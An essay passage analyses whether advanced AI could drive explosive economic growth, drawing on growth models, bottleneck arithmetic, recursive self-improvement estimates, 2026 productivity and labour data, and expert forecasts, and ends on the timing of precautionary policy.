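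The number of deaths would then depend largely on what the attack had damaged. If it only opened switches, crews could drive out and close them, as they did in Ukraine. If it destroyed large transformers, replacements could take more than a year to arrive. Emergency generators would keep some hospitals and water pumps running in the meantime, but only as long as people could deliver fuel.

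## Could such a system multiply economic growth?

One of the lowest estimates of AI's effect on economic growth is an increase of less than 0.1 percentage points a year, while in models of explosive growth the economy grows by 30% a year or more. The low estimates count what firms save when AI does some existing tasks more cheaply. The high ones assume that machines can replace workers in nearly every job, including inventing and building more machines.

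### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, a result about how savings in one part of an economy affect the whole. If firms find a cheaper way to do some tasks, total factor productivity rises by roughly those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the average saving. Acemoglu's 2024 estimate of about 0.7% over ten years comes from these steps:

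| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could affect, weighted by wages | 19.9% |
| Share of those worth automating within ten years | 23% |
| Share of all tasks affected (19.9% × 23%) | 4.6% |
| Saving on labour in those tasks | 27% |
| Saving on their total cost | 14.4% |
| Gain in total factor productivity (4.6% × 14.4%) | 0.66% |

The 27% saving on labour costs is the average from two experiments, one on writing with ChatGPT and one on customer-service agents. Labour is only a little over half the cost of the tasks, so the saving on total cost is smaller. Acemoglu then lowers his estimate to 0.53% because both experiments involved tasks that are easy to learn, and he expects smaller savings on harder ones.

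The 23% figure may be too low for language models. It comes from computer vision, where a firm often has to pay for a system built for its own purposes, and a general language model needs much less customization. If all the tasks that AI could affect were worth automating, rather than 23% of them, the gain would be 2.9%.

Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applies the same method to newer studies. It counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities. A job at 45% therefore adds nothing to the total, but a slightly better model could push it past the 50% threshold, and the whole job would then count.

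Erdil objects that both calculations start from what generative AI can do now. He says forecasters have made this mistake before. Between 2012 and 2019, the most successful AI systems learned to make predictions from labelled examples, so many people thought about AI's economic effects by asking what firms would do with cheaper predictions. Few of them would have expected software that writes programs. The study behind the 19.9% also treats a need for scientific skill as a reason to expect that a task will be hard for language models to automate, whereas Erdil expects AI to become good at scientific reasoning relatively early.

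Erdil doesn't offer replacement figures, but invented ones can illustrate how much different figures could matter. Suppose AI could do half of all tasks, 80% of those were worth automating, and their costs fell by half. The gain over ten years would be 20%, thirty times Acemoglu's estimate. That would be very large by the standards of economic policy, but it is only about 1.8% a year.

Hulten's theorem is also an approximation that works only for small changes. If machines did 90% of all work for free, multiplying that share by the 100% cost saving would give a gain of 90%. But the cost of producing everything would have fallen to a tenth, so the same spending could buy ten times as much. We therefore can't use Acemoglu's method to determine whether explosive growth is possible.

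### Workers that can be built

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses data in which growth in world output first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. One explanation for this acceleration is that new ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. This feedback loop broke around 1880, when people began to have fewer children as they got richer. Since about 1900, output per person in the leading economies has grown steadily at about 2% a year. If AI systems could replace people in both production and research, firms could use output to build more AI workers, and the loop would restart.

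Estimates of output in the ancient world are very rough, and a simple curve fitted through them reaches infinity in 2047, so the curve is not usable as a forecast. Davidson treats it as a reason not to rule out another large rise in growth. He concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation is plausible too.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, calculate how strong the restarted loop might be. Doubling the number of workers, machines and buildings should roughly double output, because a second copy of the economy could produce as much as the first. Doubling the number of researchers also raises productivity, eventually by about 25% on one estimate for the United States, even though ideas get harder to find. Total output would then be about 2.5 times its original level, which leaves more to invest in the next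 doubling.

In a simple version of this model, each doubling of workers and machines takes about 80% as long as the one before. If the first takes ten years, the second takes eight, and infinitely many doublings fit into about 50 years. Infinite output is impossible, so something outside the model has to stop the acceleration. Growth accelerates as long as doubling the workers and machines alone raises output by more than about 60%, so it doesn't depend on perfect copying.

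Growth could be explosive even without new ideas if AI workers were cheap enough. In Erdil and Besiroglu's second model, investors can buy ordinary capital or AI workers, each of which replaces one person. Output grows by more than 30% a year if

$$c \le \$150{,}000 \times s^{10/7}$$

where *c* is the cost of one AI worker and *s* is the share of output that the economy invests. They assume that an AI worker needs as much computing as a human brain, 10^15 operations a second, and put the cost at about $15,000. The economy would then have to invest 20% of its output, which is normal for a rich country. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, an AI worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produces. However, they also cite a trend in which the cost of computing halves every 2.5 years, so about a decade of progress would make up for a tenfold error.

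The $15,000 pays for computing but not for a body. The formula gives very different answers if every AI worker also needs a robot:

| What one AI worker needs | Cost | Share of output to invest |
|---|---|---|
| Computing only | $15,000 | 20% |
| Computing and a $20,000 robot | $35,000 | 36% |
| Computing and a $100,000 robot | $115,000 | 83% |

The lower robot price is what 1X charges for its NEO humanoid, and the higher one is roughly what Erdil and Besiroglu give for an industrial welding robot. Many AI workers would not need bodies at all, and a robot that works 20 hours a day could replace more than one person. Even so, cheap and capable robots would make explosive growth much easier to reach in this model.

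Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at "about even". They warn against placing much confidence in that estimate because it relies on economic models applied to conditions that nobody has observed.

### When machines do only part of the work

These models assume that machines can do nearly all work. If they can't, the result depends on how well the economy can make up for a shortage of one kind of work with more of another. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*. At zero, an economy needs its tasks in fixed proportions, as a car needs four wheels however many engines the factory has. At 0.5, more of one task can partly make up for less of another, and the formula is simple:

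$$\text{output} = \frac{1}{(1-a) + a/x}$$

If output starts at 1 and machines take over a share *a* of the economy, doing *x* times as much of that work as people did, output rises to 1/((1 − *a*) + *a*/*x*). If they take over half the economy and do ten times as much, output rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. Even if they do an unlimited amount of that half, output only doubles. The average speed of a journey follows the same formula. A driver who covered half the distance instantly would only double her average speed, because the other half would take as long as before.

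| Share that machines take over | Ten times as much work on it | Unlimited work on it | Unlimited, and freed workers move to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 | 10,000 |

The first two columns of results assume that people do exactly as much of the remaining work as before, with the same tools and methods. The last column uses Erdil and Besiroglu's assumption that all the workers and equipment freed by automation can move to the remaining tasks. Neither assumption is realistic. An accountant who loses her job could soon help in a care home, but she would need years of training to become a surgeon, and a spare office computer can't do manual work. The true ceiling would probably be between the ceilings these assumptions give, and closer to the lower one if automation happens quickly.

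The table shows why robotics matters. Suppose half of the economy's work happens on a computer. AI that did all of that work perfectly, in any quantity, would at most double output if nothing else changed. If robots then raised the automated share from 50% to 90%, the ceiling would rise from two to ten times the original output. In the pump workshop, if the mechanic spends half her day on physical repairs, free diagnosis and paperwork could at most double the number of repairs. A forecaster who expects excellent language models but clumsy robots should therefore expect a far smaller boom than one who also expects capable robots.

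AI on a screen could also improve the physical half without replacing it, for example by guiding an apprentice through a repair or designing a better wrench. It could help design the robots too. In that case the doubling would limit growth for only a few years.

These figures are levels of output, so the growth rate depends on how long the change takes. A tenfold rise over nine years means growth of about 29% a year, which is almost explosive. The same rise over 30 years means 8% a year, and a doubling over 30 years means only 2.3%.

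The ceilings also depend heavily on the elasticity. With 90% automated and the rest unchanged, the ceiling would be about 2.2 at an elasticity of 0.25 and 1,000 at 0.75. Erdil and Besiroglu take their range, 0.45 to 0.87, from research on how well machines and labour have replaced each other in the United States. That is weak evidence about how well a huge increase in one kind of work, such as programming, could make up for a shortage of another, such as plumbing.

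"Unlimited" work is also an exaggeration. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the computing hardware in the world when they wrote could run at most 100 million human-equivalent workers, compared with more than three billion human workers. Developers have since added a great deal of computing capacity, but the amount of work AI can do still depends on chips as well as software.

### Can AI research speed itself up?

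Even if robots are the bottleneck now, AI could help remove that bottleneck by speeding up research. Developers already use AI to build AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how employees wrote code and documents themselves until 2023, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and later used agents that could write entire files.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether this feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. Better algorithms let a developer train a more capable model with the same computing, and the more capable model helps to find better algorithms. They call the acceleration *self-sustaining* if progress keeps speeding up with no more human researchers and no more chips. This happens when the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

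1. **The return to research.** Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research effort has also roughly tripled, so a 1% increase in effort goes with a 1% increase in efficiency. The first number is 1.
2. **The effect of better algorithms on capability.** The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Tripling efficiency should add about seven points to it, and in the units of the formula this number is 6.5.
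3. **The effect of capability on research.** This is how much one extra point on the index increases effective research effort, as a proportion. Hardly anyone has measured it.

The third number therefore has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research effort over 15% more effective.

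Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of that period, but Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, well below the 15% threshold. Reaching that threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true gain was twofold, each point added only about 4%.

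They conclude that the feedback does not yet sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger. Changing a single input could change that conclusion. One estimate they cite has algorithms improving tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using that figure and keeping everything else the same lowers the threshold to about 7%, which is below the 9%. But the threshold rises if research effort is now growing much faster than threefold because researchers use so much AI. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's nine authors call the calibration very loose and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

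Feedback that is too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress a lot. At 9% a point, the product of the three numbers is about 0.6, and in this model algorithms would eventually improve a little over twice as fast as they would from growth in staff and computing alone. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic is therefore compatible with feedback above or below the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which progress can be rapid without amplifying itself, and self-amplification can begin before anyone sees an acceleration.

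Developers' spending suggests that they find AI increasingly useful for research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A chart that Willison describes shows the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI rising from near zero in February to about $600 in late August. But these figures don't measure how much the researchers discover with AI.

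METR has tested more directly whether AI models can make such discoveries, using NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. According to The Decoder, a news site about AI, 82 improvements had made the training 33 times as fast. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement took people about 16 hours of work, worth around $2,500 and mostly spent on ideas that failed. Six AI models, each with up to $10,000 to spend, made only small contributions when they started from an already highly optimised version.

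*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. The robot can quickly clear the low branches, which represent easy discoveries, but someone still has to reach the high ones. If the agents don't improve, the burst of discoveries will end once the easy ones have been made, but it may continue if each new model can make harder discoveries than the last.

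The bottleneck calculation also applies within AI research. If training a model involves two equally expensive processes and AI can improve only one of them, it can at most halve the total cost, however much it improves that process. Some processes also have a natural limit, so a program that already uses its chips at 50% of their capacity can become only twice as efficient. Computing power may be another bottleneck, because researchers need it for experiments and some new algorithms work well only in very large models. One study cited by Cunningham and colleagues found that training methods improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones.

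AI progress could accelerate without robots improving much. Cunningham and colleagues think AI may first speed up at tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as mathematics, software and the improvement of its own algorithms, while messier abilities improve slowly. AI companies could then have remarkable research results while the wider economy grows much as before. But the research might also produce a method that lets a model learn from very few examples and update its weights as it works. A robot with such a method might learn a trade from a few weeks in a workshop, which would extend the gains to physical work.

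The economy adds a second, slower feedback loop. More capable models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data to improve the next models. A 2026 economic model by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, which Cunningham and colleagues build on, shows that several loops can together sustain an acceleration that none could sustain alone. The revenue loop can already work inside one company whose revenue is growing quickly, long before any effect appears in national output. But it requires customers to keep paying for better models, and much of the spending so far has come from investors who expect future profits.

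### Building enough machines

Factories, mines and power stations take time to build. If production of industrial robots grew by 30% a year from about 600,000 in 2025, it would take almost 20 years to reach 100 million a year. Deployment may also be much slower than invention, which Sarma and colleagues give as one reason why surveyed AI researchers expect full automation of labour so much later than machines that can do every task.

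Erdil and Besiroglu answer that their second model still gives explosive growth if investment takes a few years to take effect, and that the delay reduces the growth rate only slightly. The reduction may be larger than that. In a simple economy that would grow by 49% a year if investment took effect immediately, an average delay of two years cuts growth to 30%, and an average delay of five years cuts it to 22%. Both rates are still many times higher than today's, so slow construction is a better reason to doubt growth far above 30% than to doubt any large acceleration.

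Production of a single complicated product can also grow much faster than 30% a year. American factories built about 2,000 military aircraft in 1939 and 96,000 in 1944, so output doubled roughly every year. At that pace, robot production would go from 600,000 to 100 million in a little over seven years. The comparison has limits, because the government paid for the aircraft and many factories had been idle after the Depression. Aircraft production also took resources from civilian goods such as new cars, and an economy can't expand every industry at once that way.

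Energy supply is harder to increase than the number of robots. If a billion AI workers each used one kilowatt, they would need almost 30% as much electricity as the whole world now generates, not counting the electricity used by robots. Sunlight brings the Earth thousands of times as much energy as people use, and robots could build solar farms, so energy use could grow enormously before reaching a physical limit. In practice, the limit is how quickly people can build power stations and connect them to the grid.

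The bottleneck formula gives a rough estimate of how much a fixed energy supply would limit growth. If energy accounts for about 5% of the economy and its supply never grew, output could still rise up to twentyfold at an elasticity of 0.5, which would take more than eleven years at 30% annual growth. But factories need time to switch to machines that use less energy, so the elasticity is much lower in the short run. At 0.2, output could only about double. An energy shortage could therefore prevent explosive growth in the first few years, even though it would matter less over several decades. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves list energy and land among the main reasons not to be confident in explosive growth.

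### Regulation, customers and human work

Governments could limit the size of training runs, restrict the data that developers may use, or require a human in courtrooms and hospitals. Erdil and Besiroglu think it unlikely that such rules would block explosive growth, because countries would have strong economic and military reasons to avoid or drop them, and cheaper training would make them harder to enforce. They expect the rules to work somewhat like nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it. They also cite Britain's attempt to ban exports of industrial machinery. Smugglers took machines and blueprints abroad, and the government had repealed the bans by the 1840s.

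The British example is weaker than it looks, because the government wanted to keep the machines for its own factories, not to stop people using them. Nuclear power is a better precedent for the other side, since strict rules and public opposition held it back in many countries for decades. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that local resistance to AI already led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Those projects could move elsewhere, but rules don't have to stop AI everywhere to slow growth. If the law reserved 10% of an economy's work for people, output could rise at most tenfold as long as the amount of that work stayed the same.

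Weak demand could also limit growth. People may not want ten times as much of what they already buy, and those who lost their wages to machines might not be able to afford it. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that in most countries, raising everyone to the living standard of the richest residents would multiply output many times without any new kind of product. Investment also creates demand, since robots, power stations and laboratories all count as output. The loss of wages is a more serious problem. Total income would still match total output, but most of it could go to the owners of the machines, who might invest it in more machines or simply hold on to it. Most people's ability to buy goods would then depend on taxes, public benefits and who owns shares.

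Finally, people may want other people to do some jobs, however good the machines are. Computers have beaten the best chess players for decades, yet audiences still watch human champions. Many people would probably also prefer a human priest, judge or nursery teacher. Erdil and Besiroglu suspect this objection underestimates AI that could do such jobs. Some preferences would surely weaken if the human service cost a hundred times as much.

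Even a strong preference for human work would not prevent an early boom. Suppose people insisted on human work for 5% of the economy. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output could grow at most twentyfold if the amount of that work stayed the same, or 400-fold if everyone who lost another job moved into it. But as machine-made goods became cheaper, a larger share of spending would go on human work. Economists call this a Baumol effect, and it explains why a haircut costs much more relative to a shirt than it did two centuries ago. If the amount of human work stayed the same and machines produced twenty times as much of everything else, output would rise about tenfold. Half of all spending would then go on human work, and unlimited further automation could only about double output again.

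## What do economic data and expert forecasts show so far?

By late November 2026, AI had changed how programmers work much more than it had changed what the American economy produces. Output per hour was growing at about the same rate as it had since 2019. Spending on data centres was large enough to raise GDP, the usual measure of a country's total output, but it counts towards GDP even if nobody uses the data centres productively.

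### Much more code, slightly more software

Programmers took up AI early and leave public records of their work, so software is a good place to look for economic effects. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a program to recognise AI-written code and ran it on more than 30 million code changes by 170,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They estimated that AI was writing 29% of Python functions (small blocks of code) in the United States.

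Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied how much of the extra code reaches users. Using records of AI use by more than 100,000 GitHub developers, they compared those who adopted a tool with similar developers who had not, before and after adoption. Tools that complete code as the programmer types raised the number of *commits* (saved changes) by 40%. Agents that work in conversation with the programmer brought the total increase to 140%, and agents that work alone brought it to 180%.

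The gains shrank at each later stage. MIT Sloan reports that developers with AI tools produced only 50% more projects and 30% more releases (versions ready for people to use). In four large app stores, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total use.

They attribute this to human bottlenecks and estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, half the value in most of the growth examples. Suppose, for illustration, that coding is half the work behind a release and that people do the other half as before. At this elasticity, 180% more coding would give 24% more releases, and unlimited coding would give only 26% more. Better coding agents would then add almost nothing until someone sped up the rest of the work, such as testing and deciding what to build.

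The figure of 180% may overstate how much more work developers did. Someone might start using an agent just as a busy project begins, and an agent might save its work in smaller pieces than a person would. The app figures probably understate the benefits. A company that writes a program for its own accounts department never puts it in an app store, and people have limited time for apps, so a better one may replace a worse one.

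### Output per hour

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives the average since late 2019 as 2.2% a year, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019, but the faster growth began three years before ChatGPT came out. Annual growth also fell from 3.0% in 2024 to 2.2% in 2025, while coding agents were spreading, as CME Group's *US: Productivity and Costs* reports. Other causes can easily hide AI's effect, so this fall doesn't show that AI slowed productivity growth.

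The 3.6% in The Tribune's headline is an annualised rate, the growth that four such quarters would produce. A single quarter is a poor guide to annual growth. A year earlier, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gave an annualised rate of 4.9% for a quarter in which productivity was only 1.9% higher than twelve months before.

One reason for the small effect is that AI assisted little of the country's work when last measured. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate that generative AI assisted 3.35% of American work hours in 2024. The economists surveyed for the paper expect about 10% in 2030. If AI makes each assisted hour a third more productive, this rise would add a little under 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Statisticians would struggle to detect that in figures that moved by 0.8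 points between 2024 and 2025.

### Why a data centre raises GDP before anyone uses it

American GDP grew at an annualised rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest in three years, according to Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026). Business spending on equipment grew at a rate of 21.8%. GDP growth is erratic, though, and a chart in Brown (2026), *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, shows a rate of only 0.2% at the end of 2025.

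Suppose a company spends $1 billion on a data centre: $600 million on imported servers and $400 million on American builders and materials. Statisticians add $1 billion to investment and subtract $600 million for imports, so GDP rises by $400 million in the year the data centre is built, even if no customer has used it yet. If the company builds an identical one the next year, GDP stays at the higher level but does not grow further, and if it builds nothing, GDP falls by $400 million. Building data centres therefore adds to GDP growth only while spending on them keeps rising.

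Productivity rises when an accountant who uses the data centre finishes more accounts in the same number of hours. The centre can also raise output per hour in its own industry, because it earns a lot of money with few staff. Total factor productivity is a stricter measure because it counts both the servers and the workers as inputs.

Imports make it easy to exaggerate how much AI adds to growth. Freedom Bunker's *Q3 GDP Revised Sharply Higher To 4.3%* (2026), a post on a partisan website, repeats a claim that AI now drives 65% of American growth and calls that figure conservative. By the post's breakdown, which adds up to the official total, fixed investment and growing stocks of goods added 3.7 percentage points to third-quarter growth, but imports subtracted about 2.6. The breakdown does not show how many of the imports were for data centres, but if many were, AI investment contributed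 far less to American output than the spending on it suggests.

Revenue is better evidence that customers find AI useful. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had a combined yearly revenue of about $30 billion at the end of 2025. Even if that grew fivefold, it would equal only about 0.5% of American GDP. Revenue also doesn't measure how much customers benefit, because a firm might pay $200 a month for a tool that saves it $2,000, or for one that saves it nothing.

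Karger and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle made $448 billion of capital investments in 2025, about 15 times the revenue of the three AI developers. The comparison is rough, because the five companies also invest in warehouses and ordinary computing, and earn money from AI themselves. But much of this spending depends on revenue that has yet to arrive. Khaleej Times mentions an AI-led fall in share prices in November. If investors lose patience, GDP growth could drop sharply even if AI remained just as useful.

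### Are young workers losing out?

The strongest sign that AI is affecting jobs comes from a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford. According to a summary by Karger and colleagues, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to other workers. Because this decline is relative, the share of jobs lost may differ. If employment in the comparison group had grown by 5%, for instance, employment in the exposed group would have fallen by about 9%. Wages in the exposed occupations rose, which would make sense if firms were keeping experienced staff and hiring fewer beginners.

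Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but it was no larger at firms that had adopted generative AI. This is strong evidence against the simple explanation that an employer buys an AI tool and then stops hiring graduates. AI could still be a cause, since a firm may stop hiring because it expects to use AI soon or because it has lost customers to a competitor that uses AI. But other causes, such as weaker demand for what these firms sell, would fit the Danish result at least as well.

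Karger and colleagues cite two more studies that found little effect on the economy as a whole. One found that the mix of occupations has stayed broadly stable. The other found that employment in highly exposed industries has grown more slowly than elsewhere since late 2022, but that wages there have not fallen.

There was no wave of layoffs in the autumn of 2026. First-time claims for unemployment benefit were at a 57-year low in November, according to Khaleej Times. But layoff figures don't measure the effect that the Stanford study describes, because they don't include graduates who were never hired.

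The Tribune reports that workers received 53.0% of output in the third quarter, the lowest share since records began in 1947. The share had already been falling for two decades before language models became useful to employers, although a decline is also what one would expect if machines were taking over work.

### What 560 people expect

Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public to forecast the American economy. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, and the average participant spent eight hours on it.

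Participants first estimated the probability of three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. In the moderate one, AI can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counted only if the AI was as cheap and reliable as a person is today.

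| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030 | Yearly growth in 2045–49 | The same, if progress by 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 62% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 59% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The growth figures are medians. For 2025–29, every group's overall forecast was 2.4% or 2.5%, so the groups differed noticeably only when they assumed rapid progress. Even then, no group's median came near the 30% that counts as explosive growth. But the economists were very unsure. Their median range for 2045–49 under rapid progress ran from 1% to 7%.

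If an economist gives rapid AI progress a 14% chance, and expects 3.3% growth with it and 2.4% without it, their average forecast is about 2.5%. Raising the chance to 50% increases the forecast only to about 2.9%. Keeping the chance at 14% but expecting 30% growth with rapid progress increases it to 6.3%. Beliefs about how much very capable AI would affect the economy therefore matter more to the forecast than beliefs about when it will arrive.

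Karger and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the answers. Different views about growth within a given scenario accounted for about 15% of the total spread in experts' forecasts for 2025–29, while different views about the chance of rapid progress accounted for less than 1%. Most of the rest was each person's own uncertainty. The calculation probably understates the importance of AI progress because it treats the slow and moderate scenarios as one. It also caps growth at 10%, which limits the effect of any forecast of explosive growth.

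The economists most often explained their low forecasts by saying that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, also lists an ageing population, trade wars, falling immigration and the years needed to build power stations and robot factories. Some economists pointed out that no developed country has ever sustained growth of 10% or more. Participants with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh these obstacles.

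The employment forecasts also assume that people will keep doing most care work. If AI progresses rapidly, the median economist expects care and service jobs to grow from about 46% of the labour force to 57% by 2050, even though robots in that scenario can help in any home and cost no more than a person. If people receiving care turned out to prefer the robots, or could not tell that they should object to them, economic growth could be much faster than 3.5%.

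The survey is still the best evidence of what economists expect, but only about 3% of the experts contacted completed it, and it closed before the strongest models of 2026 came out. In another survey in February 2026, the median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice as high as in the first survey, but forecast slightly less growth in 2025–29 if it happened. More impressive models may therefore not change economists' growth forecasts much until their effects appear in economic data.

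### A delay or a lasting limit?

The economists' comparison with electricity is a good one. Edison's company opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power in American factories. Manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s. In an older factory, one steam engine turned a long shaft, and belts connected the shaft to every machine. The first owners to buy an electric motor often used it to turn the same shaft, which saved little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, usually in a new building.

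Similarly, firms bought computers for decades before productivity growth rose in the late 1990s. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate that the annual rate rose by about 0.65 percentage points. The economists' forecasts imply that AI will add about half that amount by 2030 and about the full amount by 2050.

On this reading, a company that gives its programmers agents but reviews and releases software as before is like a factory that replaced its steam engine and changed nothing else. Over the next few years, releases should start to catch up with commits, and new companies that build their procedures around AI should gain the most. The delay could be shorter than it was for electricity, because offices already have computers and companies don't have to wait for old buildings to wear out.

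A flaw in the comparison is that people use electricity to illustrate the slow spread of technology because it succeeded, and leave out inventions that never raised productivity.

The argument for a lasting limit on economic growth from AI is that much of the economy involves work that AI on a screen barely affects. The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust*, an opinion piece by a researcher at Oxford, lists care, construction and hospitality as examples. It estimates that manufacturing, law and banking together make up about 20% of the American and British economies, so doubling their productivity would raise total output by "only 20 percent". But spread over ten years, that gain would add about 1.8 percentage points to annual growth, nearly doubling the rate in a country growing at 2%. The argument is much stronger against the 10% to 15% growth that the piece says Dario Amodei, Anthropic's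 chief executive, has predicted.

If the limit lasts, the gap between commits and releases will persist even at new companies. Prices will also fall for whatever AI makes cheaply, people will spend the savings on services such as haircuts and childcare, and investment in data centres will drop once revenue falls short of expectations.

For office work, a delay seems a better explanation so far than a lasting limit, mainly because few firms have had autonomous agents for long enough to reorganise around them. But a delay could explain any disappointing figure, so the explanation needs a date by which it can be tested. If it is right, companies founded since 2025 should have noticeably higher sales per employee by the end of 2029 than older companies in the same business. If they don't, the case for a lasting limit will be much stronger. It will take longer to tell from national figures, because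 a rise in productivity growth from 2.2% to 2.7% a year would make output per hour only about 1.5% higher after three years than it would otherwise have been.

### Why these data say little about robots

Almost all of this evidence is about AI that does computer work. The survey's scenarios each combine this kind of AI with robots, but the two have advanced at very different rates. Late-2026 models can finish some programming tasks that take a person a week, which is close to what the moderate scenario describes. Robots have not clearly reached even the slow scenario, because nobody has shown that they can unload dishwashers as cheaply and reliably as a person.

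Capable robots would probably spread more slowly than coding agents did, and almost certainly more slowly than chatbots did. A programmer can start using an agent in an afternoon, but someone has to build, deliver and maintain every robot, and may have to adapt the workplace too, as BMW did for its humanoid.

But once such robots had spread, their effect could be much larger, because they would do the work that now limits the gains from everything else, such as the physical repairs in the pump workshop. They would have the most work left to do in care, construction and hospitality, the Oxford researcher's examples of work that AI will barely affect.

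The figures to watch for robots are therefore how many hours they work without help, how much each hour costs, and whether firms that have tried a few go on to buy many more.

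## How should decisions be made before the ability exists?

Governments can wait for figures on robots' hours and costs before they change taxes or retraining schemes, but they can't safely wait for similar evidence about weapons, because that evidence might be an attack. Anyone who acts before there is evidence can err by preparing for something that never happens or by starting too late.

Sarma and colleagues, whose paper was mostly drafted by language models under human direction, explain why starting too late gets more attention than starting too early. After a disaster, everyone can see who failed to prepare. The harm from preparing too early is harder to trace. It includes rules that large companies can afford to follow but start-ups can't, restrictions on tools that defenders could have used, and research that never gets done. Fear of a catastrophe can also justify almost any spending,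 since a large enough imagined harm outweighs any cost.

### What is a precaution worth?

Suppose a harm would cost 100 units, in money or any other measure, and has a 2% chance of happening. A measure that halves the chance saves this much on average:

$$0.02 \times 0.5 \times 100 = 1 \text{ unit}$$

The measure is therefore worth buying at any price up to 1 unit. But the calculation leaves out time. Suppose the measure takes three years to build, and tests give only one year's warning of the dangerous ability. Anyone who waits for the warning before starting will finish two years after the ability arrives. If the harm would happen during those two years, the measure is worthless to them, even though the probability and size of the harm have not changed.

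Waiting has an advantage too, because the warning may never come. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the ability ever arrives and a 10% chance of the harm if it does, which again makes 2%. If the measure costs 0.8 units, starting now costs 0.8 for certain, while waiting costs an average of 0.16. The table gives the average gain after subtracting the cost, if the ability is at least three years away:

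| Circumstances | Start now | Wait for the warning |
|---|---|---|
| The measure takes one year | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| It takes three years, and the harm is equally likely at any time in the ability's first ten years | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| It takes three years, and the harm would come in the first two | 0.20 | −0.16 |

Waiting can be the better choice even for a measure that takes a long time to put in place. Waiting fails when the danger is greatest just after the ability appears, as it might be with a model that finds software flaws faster than anyone can repair them.

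Doing part of the work now and the rest after a warning is often better than building everything now or waiting for the warning to start. Suppose the first two years of work, spent on planning, hiring and legislation, cost 0.1 units and the final year costs 0.7. Someone who does the first two years' work now can finish within a year of the warning. Their average gain is 0.76, even if the harm would come as soon as the ability did. This plan has a higher average gain than building everything now as long as the chance of getting no warning is below about two in three.

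The same reasoning applies to jobs. Sarma and colleagues think economic policy can mostly respond to layoffs and wages as they change, but they point out that improving unemployment insurance and retraining takes years of legislative and administrative work. A government could pass the necessary laws now and spend most of the money only if people lose their jobs.

### Promises with a condition

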